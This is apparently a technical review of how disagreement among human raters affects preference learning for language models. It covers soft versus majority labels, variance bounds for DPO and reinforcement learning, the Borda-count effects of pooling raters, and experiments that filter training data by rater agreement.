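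They first tested the method on language models as raters, using two versions of GPT-4o and three Qwen models. Each pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of examples from a safety dataset. Depending on the model and dataset, the fitted rules predicted 71–83% of a model's labels on new examples. The researchers also told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the method recovered the difference. These tests are good evidence that the method can detect a rule when there is one, but weaker evidence that it works on people, who may apply their rules less regularly.

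Oesterling and colleagues then fitted a model to each human rater in DICES and compared its rules with those behind the safety experts' labels. Some raters called a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without correcting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The instructions didn't clearly cover either case.

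Ratings also differed between groups. In one conversation a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot talked kindly about nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

If raters disagree because they misunderstood the task, they need clearer instructions and the examples need new labels. If the policy is unclear, whoever wrote it needs to decide what it requires. If the raters' values differ, someone must decide how to represent both views. Oesterling and colleagues admit that the last two cases are hard to separate, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values.

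### Experts with different standards

If disagreement came mainly from ignorance or carelessness, experts with the same training should agree. Jafari and colleagues tested this by having three certified psychiatrists rate 360 responses from four language models to invented mental-health messages. After a 90-minute practice session, the psychiatrists used a detailed guide to score each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

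The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from real differences between the responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities. Researchers usually call agreement below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists differed most on responses about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least on responses about ADHD.

The lowest figure was for how clearly a response conveyed the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on this scale. The psychiatrist explained in an interview that a high score required the response to state outright that it came from an AI and not a professional. Another psychiatrist thought it was enough for the response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. More generally, one psychiatrist looked first for direct harm, another asked whether the person would go on to seek help,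 and the third stressed cultural context.

This is strong evidence that the strict psychiatrist was applying a standard, since guessing wouldn't produce the same score 92% of the time. The interviews are weaker evidence, because they took place after the ratings and people may describe their reasons as clearer than they were at the time. Each psychiatrist also scored each response only once, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement on the other qualities would have disappeared or reversed on a second reading.

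The result may not carry over to preference pairs either, because different standards can produce very different scores without producing a contested pair. When the more lenient psychiatrist gave a 4 on the 1-to-5 scale for clarity about limits, the strict one gave a 2 in 163 of 170 cases. If two responses both get a 4 from one expert and a 2 from the other, neither expert prefers either response on this quality.

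### Choosing between two acceptable responses

Raters can also choose different responses even though they would be happy with either. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that forced choices hide this. In their study, 20 Malaysian participants judged three responses to each of 107 prompts, with three participants per prompt, and could mark any number of responses as acceptable. The prompts came from topics that Malaysians discuss online, such as religion, language and work.

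In 70% of cases, a participant accepted more than one response to the same prompt. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to two or more of the three participants. Picking a single winner would discard the other acceptable responses. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a response with practical advice, and two also accepted another that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

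The 79% figure reflects how readily participants accepted responses, and it isn't evidence that they agreed about which ones to accept. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each judgment had been an independent draw with that chance of acceptance, two or more responses would have reached a majority on about 80% of prompts. The reasons participants wrote for each judgment are better evidence that they had thought about it.

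The simpler finding, that individuals often accept several responses, doesn't depend on whether they agree with each other. A contested pair may therefore have two good responses and no serious conflict. But a rater can find both responses acceptable and still choose the same one every time.

### Measuring a single contested example

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest a way to separate noise from signal in the variance of a set of ratings:

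$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{artifact}} + \mathrm{Var}_{\text{preference}}$$

Variance in ratings can be noise, which comes from people contradicting themselves, or preference, which comes from people who answer consistently but differently. Suppose two raters give a response a 5 and a 1. If they give the same scores a week later, all the variance is preference. If they swap scores, each has an average of 3 and all the variance is noise. The first round of scores is identical in both cases, so no one could tell them apart from that round alone.

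For a pair that five raters split 3–2, a few extra measurements would help a developer decide what to do:

| Extra measurement | Result | Sensible action |
|---|---|---|
| Check the responses for errors and ask raters what they were judging | Some raters missed an error or misunderstood the task | Correct the instructions and relabel |
| Ask the same raters again later, with the responses in reverse order | Many choices change | Record a near-tie, or discard the pair if the training method can't use ties |
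| Ask for a separate score for each response | Each rater scores the two about equally | Record a near-tie |
| Combine the repeat choices with the separate scores | Raters repeat their choices and strongly favour opposite responses | Keep the split and add raters to estimate its size |

These checks work best together. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will make the same choices when asked again, and so will one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Only asking for their reasons would show that they had judged different things.

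Retesting five raters once on a single example is also weak evidence of whether they are reliable. If all five were guessing, there would be a 19% chance that at least four repeated their choice and a 3% chance that all five did. It makes more sense to retest many contested examples and estimate how reliable the whole group is.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with 15–20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 project. If the repeats include enough contested pairs, the developer can estimate how many of the votes on those pairs were guesses. For example, if every choice is either firm or a coin flip, and raters change their answers on 20% of the repeated contested pairs, then about 40% of the original choices were guesses, because two coin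 flips match half the time.

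## What the mathematics of preference learning predicts

Suppose 60% of potential raters prefer response A to response B, and repeat questions show that this split is stable. What a model learns from this pair depends on how the developer turns the votes into training data, and the loss functions are simple enough to work out the answer by hand. The same mathematics can test the apparently conflicting claims that developers should train on low-variance data and that they should train on high-variance data.

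### Learning from a 60–40 split

If 60% of raters prefer A and the dataset keeps every vote, or a soft label of 0.6, the model trains on the soft-label loss with $p = 0.6$. The slope of this loss is $\sigma(\Delta) - 0.6$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap in favour of A. The loss therefore falls until the gap reaches $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405$ and rises after that. At that gap, the Bradley–Terry model correctly predicts that 60% of raters prefer A.

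If the dataset keeps only a majority label for A, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$. Its slope, $\sigma(\Delta) - 1$, is negative for every gap $\Delta$, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows and never reaches a minimum.

| Reward gap | Predicted share for A | Loss on all votes | Loss on the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.405 | 60% | 0.673 | 0.511 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.713 | 0.313 |
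| 3 | 95% | 1.249 | 0.049 |

In practice the gap stays finite because training stops after a few passes over the data and one network has to fit many pairs at once.

In DPO, the reward gap is $\beta$ times the change in the log of the two responses' relative probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the gap of 0.405 for a 60% preference means the log changes by 4.05, so the trained model would make A about $e^{4.05} \approx 58$ times more likely relative to B than the reference model did. The probability of a response is a product over all its tokens (words or parts of words), so if A has 200 tokens, raising the probability of each by about 2% is enough. For an 80% preference the factor is about a million, and for a majority label the factor has no limit.

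Majority labels can also point the wrong way. Five raters picked at random from this population will elect A only 68% of the time:

$$\binom{5}{3}0.6^3\,0.4^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.6^4\,0.4 + 0.6^5 = 0.683$$

If a dataset has many pairs like this one and the model can't tell them apart, it has to fit their average. With one vote per pair, 60% of the labels favour the more popular response, and the model learns the correct gap of 0.405. With the majority vote of five raters per pair, the share rises to 68% and the learned gap to 0.77. With 101 raters, the share is 98% and the gap is nearly 4. Adding raters makes the majority label more likely to identify the more popular response, but it also makes the model overestimate how much more popular that response is.

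A dataset of single or conflicting votes can teach a model the right strength of preference, provided the model learns general patterns. This fits the report in *CharacterFlywheel* that models can learn well from noisy judgments. A model that memorises individual pairs would instead learn an ever wider gap between the two responses in each pair, and on 40% of single-vote pairs the gap would favour the less popular response.

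A developer who only wants the model to give the most popular response may not mind an exaggerated gap, since A still ranks higher. The size of the gap matters more when training balances one preference against another, or against the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

### Data with large and consistent preferences

Lin and colleagues use the difference between the two losses to decide which pairs to train on. Let $p \ge 0.5$ be the chance that a rater prefers the response with the winning label. The loss on the binary label differs from the loss on all votes by $(1-p)\Delta$ in absolute value, so the mean squared error across a dataset is

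$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^2\,\Delta^2\big]$$

They then split this into two factors:

$$\big[\mathrm{Var}(p) + (\mathbb{E}[p]-1)^2\big]\times \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^2\big]$$

The left-hand factor shrinks when the average $p$ is high and when $p$ varies little from pair to pair. Lin and colleagues conclude that data with "high and consistent" preference differences bring the training loss closer to its expected value. The variance here is measured across pairs in the dataset, so it can be zero even if every pair is contested.

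The split is valid if $(1-p)^2$ and $\Delta^2$ are uncorrelated, which independence would guarantee. That might be roughly true at the start of training, when a reward model's scores have little to do with what people prefer. But the paper defines $p$ as $\sigma(\Delta)$, so $p$ and $\Delta$ determine each other. The full derivation is in the appendix to an extended version. Unless it adds an assumption that removes this dependence, the result doesn't follow from the paper's definitions.

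Without the split, the error for a single pair is

$$(1-p)^2 \ln^2\!\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)$$

| $p$ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0 | 0.026 | 0.065 | 0.078 | 0.048 | 0.002 |

The error is zero for an even split, peaks near $p = 0.78$ and falls back towards zero as opinion becomes unanimous. A dataset of 60–40 pairs therefore has a smaller error than one of 80–20 pairs, although the 80–20 preferences are stronger and both datasets have zero spread. The two formulas agree when $p$ is constant, so splitting the expectation doesn't cause this problem. Stronger preferences also increase $\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]$, which can outweigh the improvement in the other factor.

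Consistency doesn't reliably help either. If every pair has a $p$ of 0.745, the mean squared error is 0.075. If half the pairs have a $p$ of 0.5 and half have 0.99, the average $p$ is the same and the spread is much larger, but the error is only 0.001. The split formula would give an error of 1.32.

There is a better argument for a similar conclusion. Training follows the slope of the loss, so an error in the slope matters more than an error in the loss's value. On all votes the slope is $\sigma(\Delta) - p$, and on the majority label it's $\sigma(\Delta) - 1$. The difference is always $1-p$ in size, whatever the reward gap, and its mean square is

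$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(p) + (\mathbb{E}[p]-1)^2$$

This is the left-hand factor from Lin and colleagues, and it does not depend on an assumption of independence. By this measure, majority labels are worst for training on pairs where raters split almost evenly, and dropping those pairs removes the largest errors. Soft labels remove the same errors while keeping every pair.

Lin and colleagues describe each label in single-vote data as one random draw, which should sometimes favour the less popular response, but in their error formula the label always favours the more popular one. With a random vote, the slope is $\sigma(\Delta)-1$ with probability $p$ and $\sigma(\Delta)$ with probability $1-p$. This averages to $\sigma(\Delta)-p$, the same slope as when all votes are used. The variance is $p(1-p)$, which is largest for evenly divided pairs. Contested pairs in single-vote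 data therefore add noise to training but no bias.

A developer with a small dataset and one vote per pair might do well to drop contested pairs, because there are too few votes for the noise to average out. The case for dropping them weakens as the dataset grows. Lin and colleagues got better models from pairs with large reward gaps, but the formula for the loss error doesn't explain why.

### Response variance and the size of updates

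Another line of theory concerns response variance, or how much the quality of a model's own answers to a prompt varies. It began with reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of responses that score above the model's average and lowers the probability of the rest. If every likely response gets the same score, none is above or below average, so training doesn't change their probabilities.

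Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, made this precise. For a prompt $x$, let $V(x)$ be the model's average reward and $\nabla V(x)$ its gradient, the direction and rate at which changes to the model's parameters raise that average. They proved that

$$\|\nabla V(x)\| \;\le\; 6L\gamma \cdot \mathrm{Var}[r(x,y)]^{1/3}$$

where $L$ is the length of the response and $\gamma$ limits how strongly the parameters affect the network's outputs. The variance is over the responses that the model is likely to write.

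A model that answers a prompt badly every time also has low variance, so low variance doesn't mean that the model has already learned what it needs to. Razin and colleagues found many prompts with near-zero variance and poor average rewards in three of the seven text-generation datasets they examined, and reinforcement learning did little to raise those rewards. It worked better when the model was first trained on example answers. For some datasets, examples for 1% of the prompts were enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached with examples for all of them.

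In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin, Wang and colleagues used the bound on the gradient to derive a lower bound on training time. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power $-1/3$. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the lower bound is ten times higher.

Guo and colleagues carried the idea over to DPO. Their theorem uses preference variance (PVar), the variance of the chance $p$ that one of the model's responses to a prompt would beat another:

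$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x)\| \;\le\; 8\beta L\gamma \cdot \mathrm{PVar}(x)^{1/3}$$

The proof follows the plan of the 2023 result, which they credit as their inspiration. It splits the pairs by whether $p$ is within some distance $c$ of ½. Pairs within that distance contribute at most an amount proportional to $c$, because the gradients for the two orders of a pair nearly cancel. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall far from its mean, the remaining pairs make up at most a fraction $\mathrm{PVar}/c^2$ of the total. The sum $c + \mathrm{PVar}/c^2$ is smallest when $c = (2\,\mathrm{PVar})^{1/3}$, which gives the bound its power of 1/3.

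The proof has a gap, however, because it draws both responses at random from the model and never uses the label for which one won. DPO begins with a model identical to the reference model, so its implicit rewards are all zero, every $p$ is ½ and PVar is zero. The bound would then imply a zero gradient, so DPO could never start learning. The actual gradient for a labelled pair at the start is half of $\beta$ times the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, which generally isn't zero.

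Guo and colleagues prove another theorem for the version of PVar they use in practice, which they compute with a separate reward model. The bound in this theorem adds error terms to the variance, one of which is twice the largest disagreement between the reward model's scores and the implicit rewards of the model in training. PVar can never exceed 0.25. At the start of training, when the implicit rewards are zero, this error term alone reaches 0.25 if the scores of the best and worst responses are only 0.25 apart. The bound is then too loose to identify which prompts will produce small updates.

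The intuition survives in a narrower form. Suppose that raters' votes supply the labels, so that response $i$ beats response $j$ with probability $p_{ij}$. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of response $i$, the average DPO gradient at the first step is

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p_{ij}-\tfrac12)(g_i-g_j)\big]$$

When every $p_{ij}$ is close to ½, votes in opposite directions nearly cancel and the update is small. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size is at most $\beta\sqrt{\mathrm{PVar}}$ times the root-mean-square size of $g_i - g_j$. This holds only if the labels preserve how close the votes were. Guo and colleagues, in their main comparisons, labelled the highest-scoring response as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser, however small the difference in score. Such hard labels replace $p_{ij}-\tfrac12$ with plus or minus ½, so low variance no longer guarantees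 a small update.

Even a correct upper bound shows only that low variance leads to small updates. The bound allows large updates when variance is high but doesn't guarantee them, and a large update can make the language model worse. If a reward model confidently prefers responses with invented facts, the variance may be high and training will quickly teach the language model to invent them.

Razin and colleagues make the same distinction between speed and direction in a 2025 paper. They proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model, one that ranks every pair of responses correctly, can still be arbitrarily slow if its scores for likely responses are nearly equal. Training can be faster with a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives one good response a much higher score than everything else. The proof applies to a simplified model with a separate adjustable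 number for each response.

They also ran experiments with language models, using a strong reward model to stand in for human preferences. When they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model against several weaker reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the early rise in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the rise in the stand-in reward. An average of variance and accuracy had a higher correlation with the rise in the stand-in reward, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models. In another experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own reward, but it was inaccurate and didn't produce the largest rise in the stand-in reward.

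Response variance also depends on the language model. The same reward model can give clearly different scores to one language model's typical answers and nearly equal scores to another's. A developer who measures the variance for a set of prompts therefore can't assume that the figure will hold for the next model, or for the same model later in training.

### How response variance relates to rater variance

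Guo and colleagues favour prompts with high variance, while developers who filter out contested examples favour low variance among raters. These policies seem to be opposites, but a short identity shows that they can select the same data:

$$\big(p-\tfrac12\big)^2 = \tfrac14 - p(1-p)$$

The right-hand side contains $p(1-p)$, the variance of a single vote when a share $p$ of raters prefer A. This is rater variance for a choice between two responses. The left-hand side is what PVar averages. Because PVar counts each pair in both orders, a 0.9 always comes with a 0.1, and the mean of $p$ is exactly ½. For any prompt, then,

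$$\mathrm{PVar} = \tfrac14 - \text{average of } p(1-p)$$

If $p$ is the share of raters who prefer a response, PVar and rater variance always add up to a quarter.

Suppose a prompt has three responses, and raters split 90–10, 80–20 and 60–40 on the three possible pairs. The values of $(p-\tfrac12)^2$ are then 0.16, 0.09 and 0.01, averaging 0.087, and the values of $p(1-p)$ are 0.09, 0.16 and 0.24, averaging 0.163. A prompt reaches the maximum PVar of 0.25 only if raters are unanimous on every pair.

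The identity also explains how Guo and colleagues can recommend high variance and Lin and colleagues low variance when both favour clear preferences. In a dataset where every pair has a 90–10 split, PVar is 0.16, because each pair counts as both 0.9 and 0.1. Lin and colleagues count only the winning side, so every pair has a $p$ of 0.9 and the variance is zero.

All this assumes that the reward model's $p$ matches the share of raters who prefer one response to the other, which it often won't. Training on majority labels exaggerates the gap on contested pairs, and Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models predicted a clear winner even where raters were divided. A prompt can therefore have high PVar under the reward model even when raters disagree about its responses. Selecting prompts by PVar would keep some contested examples that a vote-based filter would remove.

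Neither quantity distinguishes a near-tie from divided opinion. PVar also averages over many pairs of responses to one prompt, while a preference dataset often has only one pair per prompt. Raters may agree about that pair but disagree about most of the others.

The identity doesn't show that clear preferences make better training data, either. *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, by Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, describes experimental findings on this as contradictory, with some studies favouring pairs with large reward gaps and others favouring small ones.

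### Pooling raters who want different things

A score gap of 0.405 can represent a 60–40 split exactly when each pair is considered alone. But a reward model has to give every response a single score, and those scores have to fit all the pairs at once. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when raters differ in ways that don't appear in the reward model's input. They call these differences hidden context, which could be a rater's income, the criterion they were using, or who they are.

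They proved that the reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, named after a well-known voting rule. The Borda count of a response is the average share of raters who prefer it to each possible response, with the comparison to itself counting as one half. The reason lies in the slope of the loss, which has to be zero for every response when training reaches the lowest loss. For response $a$ this means

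$$\sum_{c \ne a} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \ne a} P(a \succ c)$$

so its predicted shares of the vote add up to its actual shares. A response with a higher score has higher predicted shares overall, so it must also have higher actual shares overall. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score, and raters who compare all pairs equally often.

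An example from the paper shows how this can go against the majority. Three groups of raters value responses A, B and C as follows:

| Share of raters | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

A beats both B and C by 60–40 and has by far the highest average value, but B beats C by 90–10. The Borda counts are 0.57 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.33 for C, so the reward model ranks B first.

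Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these votes gives B a score of 1.17, A a score of 1.03 and C a score of 0. These scores predict that 54% of raters prefer B to A, but 60% prefer A. No set of three scores could match all the votes, because fitting the 60–40 and 90–10 results would require A to beat C by about 93–7.

Majority labels would have put A first here, since it wins both of its comparisons. Leaving C out of the data would also have put A first, because with only two responses the Borda count follows the majority. Keeping every vote therefore gives the right gap for one isolated pair but can give the wrong order for three responses, and the order of A and B depends on which other responses raters saw.

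The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. Raters who like A best could help it by voting for C over B, even though they prefer B. If 15 of every 100 raters did this, B's count would fall to 0.55 and A would come first. A rater would need to know a lot about the other votes to do this deliberately, so it's a bigger concern for systems that learn from organised groups of users than for ordinary paid rating.

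Pooling is harmless if the differences between raters are just noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the reward model ranks responses by their average value if each person's deviations from that average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for every response, under a mild condition on that distribution. Errors of the same typical size on every response would satisfy this. In the example above, the deviations don't follow the same distribution, because people differ enormously about A and not at all about C.

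They also tested pooling on Anthropic's HH data, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They compared reward models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful response in 52.4% of pairs, the one trained only on harmlessness in 3.7%, and the one trained on both in 25.1%. Before training, the researchers had used GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion, because reward models could otherwise guess the criterion from the prompt. The experiment therefore shows the effect that fully hidden context can have, and the effect in the original data was probably smaller.

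Better pooling can't recover how much each rater cares, because votes don't record it. Suppose a chatbot for college applicants can mention a grant for low-income students. If the mention slightly annoys 80% of users (a loss of 1 each) and benefits the other 20% (a gain of 10 each), the average effect is a gain of 1.2. But 80% of the votes go against mentioning it. A soft label of 0.8 accurately records the size of the majority but still favours the option with the lower average value.

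Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can reliably find the average value raters place on an option from comparisons alone, even with unlimited comparisons. Suppose everyone values A at 0. In one population, half the raters value B at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. Both populations split 50–50 between A and B, so their comparisons look the same, although B has a higher average value than A only in the first.

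Scoring each response separately would distinguish these populations, and a model trained to predict the scores by least squares would learn the average value. This works only if a given score means the same thing to every rater. The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues applied different standards, so the same score did not mean the same thing to each of them.

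## Training experiments that sort examples by human agreement

The calculations suggest that contested pairs do the most harm when a dataset has few votes per pair or keeps only the majority label. To test this directly, researchers can sort training examples by how far raters agreed, train a model on each group and compare the results. Few have done so, partly because few datasets keep individual votes and partly because it's cheaper to sort examples by a model's scores. The experiments also measure different outcomes: summary quality, label accuracy, toxicity and, in one case, how well a chatbot follows instructions.

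### Four sets of summary comparisons

Gooding and Mansoor (2023) ran an early controlled test in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They started with 64,832 human judgments, each a choice between two summaries of a Reddit post, and kept the pairs that more than one person had judged. On one pair, 22 people split 11–11 between two summaries of a question about a road trip, while on another, all 22 preferred the same summary of a post about dating a married man.

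Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: the pairs with the highest rater agreement, the pairs with the lowest, a set that matched the spread of agreement in the original data, and a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other pairs. The model trained on the set that matched the original spread was the most accurate and improved fastest, while the one trained on the lowest-agreement pairs was clearly the worst.

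They also had each reward model score summaries of news articles that experts had rated on four qualities. The table gives the Kendall rank correlation between the model's scores and the experts' ratings. A correlation of 1 means both rankings of the summaries are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The last column is the average of the other four.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
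|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Spread | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The model trained on pairs with a range of agreement levels did best on coherence and relevance, which automatic measures capture poorly. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that raters agree when one summary is obviously better, so a model that sees only such pairs may learn superficial cues, such as bad grammar. They suggest that harder pairs would teach it finer distinctions.

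However, the random set did best on average, and the paper acknowledges that its distribution of agreement was close to that of the spread set. The two sets still produced correlations with factual consistency of 0.69 and 0.35. Agreement can hardly explain that gap, so the smaller differences in the table may also come from which 2,000 pairs each set happened to contain. Only the poor result for the lowest-agreement set is large and consistent enough to be convincing.

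In the last part of the experiment, Gooding and Mansoor used each reward model to train a small language model to write summaries. They measured the results with ROUGE, a family of scores that measure how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. The set with a range of agreement levels gave the highest scores before the models began to overfit, and the lowest-agreement set gave the worst. The highest-agreement set didn't raise two of the three ROUGE scores, even though its reward model was fairly accurate. But ROUGE is a weak test of quality. ROUGE-L, one of those two scores, had a correlation of at most 0.29 with any of the experts' ratings.

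The main confound is that the lowest-agreement set had poor labels as well as difficult pairs. When raters split 11–11, there is no majority winner, so any label is arbitrary. The experiment is good evidence against training on contested pairs alone, but developers usually have to decide whether to leave them in a larger dataset. The good results for the spread and random sets suggest that a mixture does little harm.

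Some of the disagreement in this dataset may also have been easy to resolve. Researchers on the original project agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80% when one was a human-written reference. After they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Researchers who changed their answers may have noticed things they had missed or gone along with their colleagues.

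### Filtering against a random sample of the same size

Keeping only high-agreement examples also shrinks the dataset. If a model trained on the filtered data does as well as one trained on everything, the filter may have picked good examples, or the full dataset may have been larger than necessary. Training on a random sample of the same size helps separate these explanations.

In *RA-DPO*, Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for a model that decides whether social media posts are sexist. Six people labeled each post in their main dataset. For DPO, they treated the majority's label as the winning response and the opposite label as the losing one. They then ranked the 5,536 training posts by a score that gave agreement a weight of 0.8. The other 0.2 was for GPT-4o-mini's confidence when it rated each word's relevance to sexism.

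The results for GPT-4o are below. F1 combines the share of the model's flags that are correct with the share of posts it should flag that it does flag, and here it's an average over the two labels.

| Training data | Posts | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.724 |
| Only posts with a 3–3 split | 665 | 0.653 |
| Unanimous posts | 554 | 0.800 |
| Top 30% by score, all unanimous | 1,661 | 0.821 |
| Top 50% by score | 2,768 | 0.819 |
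| Random 50% | 2,768 | 0.814 |
| All posts | 5,536 | 0.821 |

Wang, Raeissi and colleagues compared the top-ranked posts with a random set of the same size in five tests across two datasets and three models. None showed a significant difference, and the random set was slightly ahead in two. The top 30% matched the full dataset, but that result alone doesn't show that filtering helped, since a random half did about as well as the top half.

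Filtering for unanimous posts could do harm when the training set was small. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 554 unanimous posts had an F1 of 0.512, compared with 0.543 when trained on 554 random posts (p = 0.03). The disadvantage disappeared when the researchers kept the original mix of agreement levels and picked the top-scoring posts within each level. A similarly small Qwen model showed almost no difference. These results fit those of Gooding and Mansoor, whose highest-agreement set also had no clear advantage over a mixture.

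In both experiments, training only on the most contested examples did not improve the models. Training on the 3–3 posts left GPT-4o worse than it had been with no training. The small number of posts can't explain this, because an even smaller set of unanimous posts improved the model. A 3–3 split has no majority, so the labels on those posts were arbitrary. The two small models ended up about where they began.

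Wang, Raeissi and colleagues also gave the high-agreement posts more weight by including each one twice. F1 was 0.826, too close to ordinary DPO's 0.821 to count as an improvement.

Fine-tuning helped mostly on clear cases. Excluding the one trained on 3–3 splits, the fine-tuned GPT-4o models correctly labelled 91–94% of the test posts on which at least five of the six raters agreed. On the more divided posts they scored 63–67%, only slightly above the original model's 61%. At least a third of the raters rejected the label counted as correct for each divided post, so a low score there doesn't necessarily mean poor judgment.

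This task was narrow, with only two possible answers, so a filter that didn't help here might still help a chatbot that writes long responses. The experiment does show why judging any filter requires a random sample.

### Flipping labels at random

Mixed datasets could do well because reward models tolerate many bad labels. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) tested this in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* by swapping the winner and loser in randomly chosen pairs. They used four public preference datasets and four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

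With 30% of the labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The lowest figure came from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters trained on Anthropic's HH data. Shen and colleagues conclude that flipping has little effect until it reaches 30–40% of labels. But measuring accuracy as a share of the best accuracy understates the loss, because a model that guesses is right half the time. If a reward model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 90% of that leaves it at 63%, a loss of 7 of its 20 points above chance. Keeping 79% would leave it at about 55%, barely better than guessing.

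The reward models' confidence fell more steadily. As the researchers flipped more labels, the predicted chance that the winning response would win moved towards 50%. The Bradley–Terry model explains why. If a share $p$ of raters prefer response A and each label has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being flipped, the share of labels that favour A becomes

$$p' = \tfrac12 + (1-2\varepsilon)\big(p-\tfrac12\big)$$

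When a fraction $\varepsilon = 0.3$ of labels are flipped, a 90–10 preference looks like 66–34 and a 60–40 preference looks like 54–46. The reward gap for the 90–10 pair shrinks from 2.20 to 0.66, but A still ranks first. The order reverses only if more than half the labels are flipped, although a weaker signal takes more data to learn.

Lower confidence can make a reward model better calibrated. Shen and colleagues measured the gap between the reward models' predicted probabilities and how often the preferred response won. On UltraFeedback, the average gap was 0.183 with the original labels and 0.086 with 30% of them flipped, so the noise partly corrected for overconfidence.

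The formula also explains why Gooding and Mansoor's lowest-agreement set failed. Random flips leave some of the original signal in every pair, including the clear ones. In a set of evenly split pairs, $p - \tfrac12$ is already close to zero, so the votes provide almost nothing to learn from.

Random label flips fall equally on all kinds of pairs, so they tend to cancel. Real disagreement can be systematic. For example, a minority of raters who want short answers will vote the same way on every pair where length differs, which can teach the reward model a pattern. Tolerance for random flips is therefore weak evidence that contested pairs are harmless.

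Shen and colleagues also tested whether pairs of responses with dissimilar text make better training data. They compared sets of these pairs with random sets of the same size. The dissimilar pairs often helped the smallest model but made little difference for models with at least a billion parameters.

### Five ways to combine toxicity ratings

The experiment most favourable to keeping disagreement is in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate 1,761 responses to prompts about gender. A model without safety training wrote the responses, sometimes with instructions to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. Each participant rated five responses from 1 to 5 on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and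 helpfulness. Each response had 3.1 raters on average, and ratings of the same response differed in about 85% of cases.

Ali and colleagues prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways, then used DPO to train seven language models on each version. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change from the original models. The label counts are estimates based on the study's design, because the paper doesn't report the size of each training set.

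| Treatment | Approximate number of labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Pick one rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only responses with full agreement | 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal. But the training sets differed in size, which complicates this conclusion. The version with every rating had about three times as many labels as the majority version and about 20 times as many as the full-agreement version. The full-agreement version may have done poorly simply because 260 labels are too few.

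Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority voting, because both produce one label per response. Averaging also hides disagreement, yet it achieved about 85% of the advantage that keeping every rating had over majority voting. Most of that advantage therefore can't come from preserving individual views.

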